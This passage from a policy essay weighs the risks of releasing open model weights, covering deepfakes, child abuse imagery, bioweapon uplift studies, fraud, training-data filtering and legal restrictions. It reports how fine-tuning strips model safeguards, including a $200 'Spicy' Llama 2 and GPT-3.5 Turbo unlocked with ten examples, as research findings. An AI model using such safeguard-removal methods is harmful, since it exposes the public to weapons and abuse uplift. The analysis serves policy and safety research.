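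Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders. Chan and colleagues focus on governments, the defenders with the most resources, and argue that they gain less than attackers. To deter an attack, a government has to find out who was responsible, and it usually fails because it lacks sensors in the right places rather than a model to interpret the readings. A government that needs such a model can already afford one, and fine-tuning doesn't help it arrest or punish anyone.

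This reasoning is plausible for chemical and biological attacks but weaker elsewhere. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper fine-tuning could improve the search for software flaws, making attacks more frequent but less damaging overall. They call the balance between attack and defence very uncertain. Many defenders against hacking are companies, not governments, and some need open weights, as Hugging Face did in 2026.

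The other half of their case concerns methods that let many people share the cost of training. One method trains a single model on computers in different places. In an experiment they cite, this took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data centre, although the connections between the machines were 100 times slower. Another method merges models that different people have fine-tuned, such as one that knows a minority language and one that can do a particular task. Chan and colleagues worry that such methods will produce many capable models that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities. Proper testing can require months of work by experts, and the people who share the training may be anonymous.

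Shared training makes oversight harder, but it doesn't clearly make withholding weights more useful. Volunteers who could pool enough computing power to pre-train a strong model would no longer need anyone else's weights. Merging depends more on released weights, because fine-tuned models normally have to start from the same base to be merged. A release gives scattered groups that base, though Chan and colleagues call large-scale merging highly speculative.

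It could take more than a decade for pre-training to become so cheap that anyone can do without published weights, contrary to the objection that this will happen soon. If a model costs $100 million to train and the price halves every nine months, it takes about 12 years to fall to $1,000. At the slower and faster rates of progress in published methods, 1.6-fold and 2.8-fold a year, it would take about 24 and 11 years respectively. But hobbyists don't have to wait that long if a company publishes an equal model first, as Meta did by matching GPT-4.

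Most people who benefit from easier fine-tuning mean no harm. Chan and colleagues give as examples academics who study how models fail, speakers of languages that large developers neglect, and campaigners who would otherwise depend on a few wealthy companies. Releasing weights helps these people too, so even a large value of M × s × u doesn't settle whether a developer should withhold them.

### Deepfakes of real people

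The claim that lack of skill holds people back is best supported for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Much of the demand is for sexual images of women made without their consent.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured the supply of models that make such images. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing altered image models, they found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", four-fifths of them adapters. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also examined 15,349 altered versions of two open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 intended to depict a particular person, 96% depicted women.

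The researchers chose not to run the models, so these figures come from names, tags and descriptions and don't measure how many of the resulting images were sexual. Makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to hide what a model was for. Download counts also don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made.

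Hawkins and colleagues report that people can make a model in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They took these figures from tutorials and makers' descriptions and did not time any beginners. The 15 minutes presumably excludes finding the photographs, installing the software and failed attempts. Even so, the work is much easier than the museum's catalogue project, because the user can see at once whether the result looks right.

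Most people who use these models didn't make them. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a celebrity model, and their models averaged about 5,300 downloads per account. Nearly half had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Someone who wants fake images of a famous actor can use a model made by a more skilled stranger, so tutorials make little difference. Tutorials matter more when the target is a private person, because nobody else is likely to have trained a model of her. Some of the "celebrities" were already fairly obscure, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

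People who lack the skill can also pay for it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 requests for which Civitai users offered rewards between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for adapters. The average reward was $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for everything else, though some customers paid extra privately. Customers awarded the money in 84% of cases. The researchers identified 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, of which 289 targeted women and 24 were openly sexual. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but some continued to appear.

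With a price of only $5 or $6, lack of skill was probably never much of a barrier for anyone willing to ask a stranger to train a model. But asking leaves a record, and the stranger can refuse. When other users challenged one customer about his example pictures, he claimed they showed his wife. The main thing that easy tools add may be that people can train a model at home without having to explain themselves to anyone.

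The best evidence on how people acquire the skill comes from Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*. They collected 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where people share sexual deepfakes and the means of making them. By their automated count, users asked others to make an image 17,702 times and got one 62 times. About three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Demand for images went largely unmet, and many people responded by trying to learn to make their own.

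Of the 172 users who posted under a name and shared images they had made, 71 had first appeared in another role. Of those 71, 40 (56%) had previously been in contact with a teacher, meaning someone who posted guides or answered questions. Medeiros and colleagues think teachers help newcomers become makers, and suggest that disrupting the teaching might work better than removing images. But they don't report how many users who never made an image had also been in contact with a teacher. Active users would meet more teachers and be more likely to make images anyway, so the 56% doesn't show that teaching caused the change. Over 95% of the comments were anonymous, and the users who chose a name may not be typical.

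The harm can also reach people the user knows personally. When one user of the forum asked how to make images of people they knew, another recommended the usual guide and claimed to have made a model of every girl they knew. If that is true, one person with an open-weight model and a guide made models of acquaintances, which no shared collection of celebrity models could have provided.

Many others don't train a model. Medeiros and colleagues found links on Reddit to 54 commercial apps that remove the clothes from people in photographs and take no skill to use. Withholding weights would not directly affect the people who use these apps. It might affect the apps' operators, if the apps use altered open-weight models, but operators need to know much more than a tutorial teaches.

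### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and works to get them removed, said it found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

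The increase is less steady over a longer period. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* reports that videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Subtracting these leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, so still images fell by about a third before rising again. The 4,512 that Pandey reports therefore seems to cover only still images, and the comparison with 2026 leaves out videos, which had grown fastest. The counts also depend on where analysts look, and one offender can produce thousands of images.

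Offenders fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that they can use photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary by a British legal centre, lists fine-tuning among the advances behind the increase in this material because it lets users produce it to order. Neither source gives the number of people who train models or how many learned from a guide. The increase could be the result of easier fine-tuning equipping more offenders, but it could also come from a small number of skilled offenders using better video models.

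Closed models can produce illegal images too. In January 2026, X restricted its chatbot Grok after users had instructed it to sexualise pictures of women and children. X could impose the restrictions only because the model ran on its own machines.

### Biological weapons

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested what an altered model might offer a terrorist. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the non-profit SecureBio, recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. Each spent one to three hours pretending to be a terrorist who wanted the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants.

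The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, then the largest open-weight language model. The original version nearly always refused, but the one the researchers called "Spicy" nearly always tried to answer because a developer had already fine-tuned it to ignore its safety training.

That fine-tuning had cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the chips to train Llama 2 70B from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million, at least 15,000 times as much. They spent another $20 training the altered model on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it. This matches Chan and colleagues' expectation that removing safeguards would be easier than adding abilities.

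No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came very close. Several concluded that someone with the right laboratory skills could feasibly get it. The researchers could get the missing information from the altered model, but they knew what to ask and could recognise a false answer. The participants lost a lot of time to invented references and facts.

The main objection to the experiment is that it had no comparison group. All 17 participants could use both models and search the web, so nobody can tell how far they would have got with a search engine alone. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was otherwise unobtainable. They argue that a model saves time, explains difficult material and makes a plan seem feasible, and that this affects what people do. That may well be true, but the experiment couldn't measure it without a search-only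 group.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fine-tuning skill, because none of the participants fine-tuned anything. Someone else had made and posted the altered model. According to Gopal and colleagues, an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared within two days of Meta's release. Since anyone could download such a version, tutorials would have added few new users.

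Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous experts could make it. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier.

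Few outsiders have experience, chips or training software comparable to OpenAI's, so the result is a rough upper bound on what a beginner with a tutorial could have done with gpt-oss at the time. That bound could later be exceeded, because people can apply newer methods to the same weights. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its model was safe to publish. The test measured the model's answers, not whether anyone could act on them.

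Researchers addressed that last question in a randomised trial published in 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks like those needed to work with viruses. About four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the core series, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group.

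The difference is far too small to suggest that the models did harm, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate might not have been statistically significant. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

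The trial suggests that a lack of hands-on skill still stopped most novices in 2025, as Collins would have expected. It also weakens the claim that a lack of fine-tuning skill is what holds back would-be terrorists. A group that fine-tuned a model perfectly would still have to do the laboratory work, and the models novices used in the trial helped only modestly with that. People who already have the laboratory skills might gain more from an altered model, but the trial did not test them.

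### Fraud and hacking

Criminals who want help with fraud or hacking mostly seem to use models that other people have trained. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that a chatbot advertised to criminals as a custom-built model ran on commercial products, including Google's Gemini. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one version of WormGPT, a chatbot sold for criminal use, ran on Grok and another ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Cato's researchers thought the sellers had changed the models' instructions and might also have fine-tuned the models, but had not built them from scratch.

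Some criminals use ordinary paid AI services. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The criminal didn't need fine-tuning or access to the model's weights, and Anthropic could close the account once it noticed.

Threat reports probably understate how often criminals use open-weight models, because companies that sell models can see what happens on their own services but not what a criminal runs at home. Criminals might also switch to open-weight models if the companies became better at detecting misuse. For now, writing a fluent scam email doesn't require a specially trained model, so few fraudsters are likely to be held back only by a lack of fine-tuning skill.

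### When an equal model is already public

The share of people held back by skill, s, seems to be highest for deepfakes. But models good enough to make them have been public since Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022. Someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate doesn't need the best image model, so the share who depend on any particular new release, u, is low. In biology, the first open-weight model to match the best closed ones might offer something no other public model did, which would make u high. But the skill people lack in biology is mostly laboratory skill.

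A new release can still matter when older models are available, if it is better or easier to adapt. The clearest example is Flux, which Black Forest Labs published in August 2024, nearly two years after Civitai began hosting altered versions of Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues found a substantial jump in new celebrity models that month, and uploads reached almost 2,400 in December. By then about 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Among the altered models they examined on both sites, 29% of those based on Flux were deepfakes, compared with 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion.

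Some of the people who adapted Flux would have adapted Stable Diffusion if Flux had never appeared, so the jump in uploads overstates the effect of the release. Interest in deepfakes was also growing before August 2024. But if existing models had been just as good, uploads probably would not have jumped in the month of the release. Withholding Flux would probably have prevented some deepfakes, at least until another company published a comparable model.

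Hacking could become a stronger case than any of these. It is done entirely on computers, so it doesn't require laboratory skill. It also suits reinforcement learning, because practice problems are easy to find and a program can check whether an attempt worked. Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, so a new release could add to what is already openly available. But nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

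Developers also have to consider tools that don't exist yet, because they can't take published weights back. AI agents can already do much of the work of post-training a small model, and beginners may be able to misuse a model two years after its release even if only experts could at first. Newer open-weight models will have appeared by then, and most people would rather adapt those. The older release is therefore most dangerous if tools improve quickly and no better open model replaces it, which could happen if the few companies that publish strong models stopped.

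## Restricting weights, training services or tutorials

Nobody can recall published weights, so developers have to decide on any limits on them before release. Other measures remain possible later or for future models. Developers can withhold training details or keep dangerous material out of the training text. Training services can turn customers away, hosting sites can delete models, and governments can ban particular tools or guides.

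| Measure | What becomes harder | Whom it mainly stops | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Getting a model to alter | Everyone who can't train an equal one | Researchers, and groups that need their own copy |
| Holding back data, settings and methods | Training from scratch | Small groups, for a few months | Anyone who wants to check or repeat the work |
| Filtering the training text | Restoring the missing knowledge | People without expert data | Scientists in the same field |
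| Vetting customers of training services | Fine-tuning very large models | People who can't run many chips themselves | Customers who want privacy |
| Deleting models from hosting sites | Finding a ready-made altered model | People who can't make their own | Makers of lawful models that a site deletes by mistake |
| Criminal law | Nothing technical, but the risk of prison rises | People the police can identify | Few people, if the law is narrow |
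| Removing tutorials | Learning the steps | Beginners without an AI agent | Students, teachers and hobbyists |

### Staged release and research access

A developer can withhold weights for a limited time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give them only to approved researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers in universities, governments and companies could get OPT-175B this way. Giving that many people access allows a good deal of research but also makes an eventual leak likely, because each of them could pass on a copy.

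Developers can avoid leaking the weights by keeping the model on their own machines and letting approved researchers send it requests. Cottier generally favours this for the most advanced systems that have clear uses in research or commerce. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* explains why today's paid services are a poor substitute for weights. Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it. On one test of identifying prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The services also add hidden instructions and filters, so a researcher can't tell which part of the system produced an answer.

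Developers could solve much of this by keeping old versions available and letting researchers use the model without the surrounding software. As of 2026, the paper's researchers knew of no company that promised lasting access to fixed versions. Even that access would not be enough for researchers who want to trace a model's behaviour to its internal parts, because they need the weights themselves.

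### Data, settings and methods

A developer that withholds weights can also hold back the details that would help others train an equivalent model. In 2022, Cottier advised developers not to publish large new datasets. He suggested that dataset owners could instead keep the text private and let others train models on it.

By Cottier's own estimates, the effect would be modest. EleutherAI lost two months for lack of open training code, and about four weeks for lack of public training text and code for preparing it. Copying GPT-3's published settings saved it about a month. If none of this time overlapped, the difference between publishing everything and publishing nothing would be about four months for a small group, and less for a richer one such as Meta. Cottier thought such details made no significant difference to Google and DeepMind, which already had the engineers, text and chips and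 had lacked only the insight that a model like GPT-3 was worth building.

Holding back data and settings delays the groups that were already furthest from matching the leaders. It also prevents outsiders from finding out what a model was trained on, which they can do with the Olmo releases.

Research methods may matter more, since Cottier put research insights first when he ranked what developers publish by its potential for harm, ahead of training data, models, software tools and training code. He proposed that the leading companies discuss privately which insights to withhold. He guessed that there was a 20% chance (with a range of 1% to 50%) that such talks would lead them to publish one fewer major insight a year. His example of a major insight was a finding about how much text to use for a model of a given size, which cut the computing needed for the same performance to about a third.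 His recommendations were tentative, and he thought the next step was to study whether they were worth following.

The leading American companies have since become more secretive, but Chinese companies and participants in the nanoGPT speed contest keep publishing methods. An agreement among three companies would now achieve much less than it might have in 2022. To be effective, it would also have to include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and the contest's many volunteers.

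Kembery also wants governments to pay more attention to algorithms and data. Limits on computing power appeal to regulators because large data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, but almost any fine-tuning job would fall below those limits.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training text

A developer can publish the weights but make the model less useful to someone who wants to alter it. Fine-tuning easily removes a model's habit of refusing, because the weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. It is much less effective at producing dangerous answers if the model never learned the subject.

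O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed text related to biological weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge.

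The researchers built the filter by having a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training text for those terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training took.

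Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and on a version without answer choices they did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall noticeably.

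The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents. The filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add in post-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

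Good training text may be harder for an attacker to get. Preparing WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect than this harmless stand-in. Filtering therefore hinders the part of fine-tuning that tutorials don't make easier.

But the defence has a large gap. A filtered model answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the request, so a user who can find the right paper can have the model explain it. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts how a model handles a chosen subject, blocked this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person could then find it without the model. That is less convincing for a beginner who can't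 understand the paper alone.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

The study has other limits. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than laboratory work. A cleverer attack might also succeed. The researchers took their definition of dangerous text from an existing benchmark, but a real developer would have to decide for itself what counts as dangerous. Several large developers say they filter their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

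Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. It works when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents. In other studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. Filtering would do little about deepfakes, because a model that can draw people needs only a few photographs to learn to draw a particular person.

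Removing this material would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists. When the researchers tested whether the model still knew ordinary biology, they left out virology because it overlapped too much with the removed material. They suggest that a company running a closed model could give trusted users a database of the missing material. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this for only some users.

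### Training services and hosting sites

A hosted training service can check who its customers are and what they want to train. Tinker's original waiting list let Thinking Machines Lab review each customer, but the service is now open to everyone. A rejected customer can instead run a free framework on rented chips. This is easy with a small model but hard with one with a trillion weights, so vetting matters most for the largest open-weight models.

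Harmless training examples can also damage safeguards, so checking the examples isn't enough. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the filtered models knew no more about the dangerous subject than before. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A careful company would also test the finished model before the customer downloads it. Customers with confidential records might not want a company to read them, and could reasonably prefer to train on their own machines.

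Restrictions on hosting sites affect people who want a model that somebody else has already altered. Most people who use celebrity deepfake models didn't make them, so deleting the models could stop many more users than makers. A ban alone does not seem to be enough, since requests for deepfakes continued on Civitai after the site prohibited them. Offenders can also use their own sites. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous web page with links to altered models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

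Hugging Face is the most important site for language models, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

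Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' models, clouds and chips. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the pledge and seems unlikely to restrict fine-tuning on its own initiative. But one company would own the main place to download open weights and several of the free libraries for changing them, so a government that wanted a model or tool withdrawn could put pressure on that company.

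### What the law covers

Britain has gone furthest in banning altered models based on their purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The word covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can apply to an adapter file or a website as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Making such images with AI was already illegal, but the fine-tuned models were not. The police may now be able to act when they find a model but no images.

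People who receive such a model without asking for it have a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. Hosting companies are not liable for a user's file if they didn't know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. The government promises in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Ministers can also let approved organisations possess these models to test them.

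Parliament also changed the law on manuals. Possessing advice on sexually abusing children has been an offence since 2015, but the law did not cover advice on making realistic computer-made images. The Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making such images with AI in March 2023, and two months later found another on training models with existing abuse photographs. The new Act extends the offence to advice on making these images with AI. A general lesson on adapters remains legal, although it teaches most of the same steps.

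The offence on image generators won't apply until ministers bring it into force, and the official legislation website still marked it as prospective in late August 2026. Other parts of the Act began on 29 April and 29 June, while some await further regulations, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences what is already in force*. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists a ban on making or supplying "nudification tools" but doesn't mention possession.

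These offences depend on what somebody made or adapted a tool to do, which can be hard to prove. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that many models can produce both legal and illegal material, and he expects the distinction to blur further. An offender could keep a model adapted for legal pornography and use it to produce illegal material. The European Union is taking a similar approach to these offences. In June 2026 its Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to criminalise designing, adapting, possessing or distributing AI systems meant specifically for producing child sexual abuse material, with penalties of up to two years in prison.

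EU law treats ordinary fine-tuning much more lightly. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who can't find out that figure can use a third of 10²³ operations instead, unless the model is among the most powerful. At nanochat's price per operation, that much computing would cost about $57,000.

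Very little fine-tuning comes close to using a third of the computing that trained the original model. Turning the Olmo 3 base model into a reasoning model took only about 9% of the computing used for the base. The test therefore spares museums and universities from paperwork, along with people who strip out safeguards. The $200 job that produced the "Spicy" version of Llama 2 cost thousands of times less than a third of the original training. Computing power is a reasonable way to identify who has in effect built a new model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is.

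### The case against restriction

The most direct objection to banning tutorials is free speech, since they are writing about a legal activity. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a ban on some computer-made child abuse images because producing them had involved no real child. Congress replaced it the next year with a narrower law. A ban on teaching people to fine-tune models would presumably be much harder to defend. The British offence on manuals avoids most of this problem by covering only advice about abuse, but that leaves out the general guides most beginners use. Those guides are already on many computers, and a chatbot can write a new one on request.

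Researchers have a stronger practical complaint about restricting weights, because some of their work requires access to them. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Of the 516 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. In nearly all of the 137 papers they reviewed that used closed models, researchers only sent the models requests and studied the replies.

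One analysis lists eight kinds of use, five of which are possible only with weights, including further pre-training, compressing a model, and combining several models into one. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings also mostly need weights, because paid services allow only limited versions of both. Sending requests is the only use that works equally well with a closed model.

Miller and colleagues picked well-cited papers that named open models, so their count shows the variety of this research but not how much of science depends on it. The count is also weak evidence about the newest models. GPT-2 was involved in 49 of the papers, more than some much newer models, and most of the models studied had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Withholding all weights would have stopped this work, but withholding one unusually dangerous model for several months would have stopped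 very little of it.

Groups that work on small languages would find it harder to get by with only a hosted service. SEA-LION's adaptation of Llama, for example, included a kind of further pre-training that needs the weights. A company could do this on its own machines for an approved group, but the group would then depend on the company's prices and its interest in a language with few paying customers. Such groups could still use older open-weight models, though those may be weakest in the languages the groups work on.

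Safety research also relies on open tools. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the design of an earlier open model, trained on public text and used donated chips. If developers had kept that design and text private, outsiders would have struggled to find out whether filtering training data works. Openness can still have exceptions. The researchers published their code and models but held back the text their filter had removed, which would have been a convenient training set for an attacker.

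The hardest objection to answer is Kembery's warning that too much regulation could concentrate control of AI in a few hands and let some people's values prevail over others'. Withholding weights lets a few companies decide who may use the strongest models, and for what. Vetting customers adds to this concern, since a company that rents out training may also sell models that compete with theirs.

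A public body could approve researchers and hear appeals, so that companies would not be judging their own rivals. This would shift some of the companies' power to a government, which many people would trust no more than the companies. Setting an end date for withholding is a simpler safeguard, because a company that has promised to publish a model after six months can't use safety as a lasting excuse for keeping it private. Most companies that withhold their best models today have set no date.
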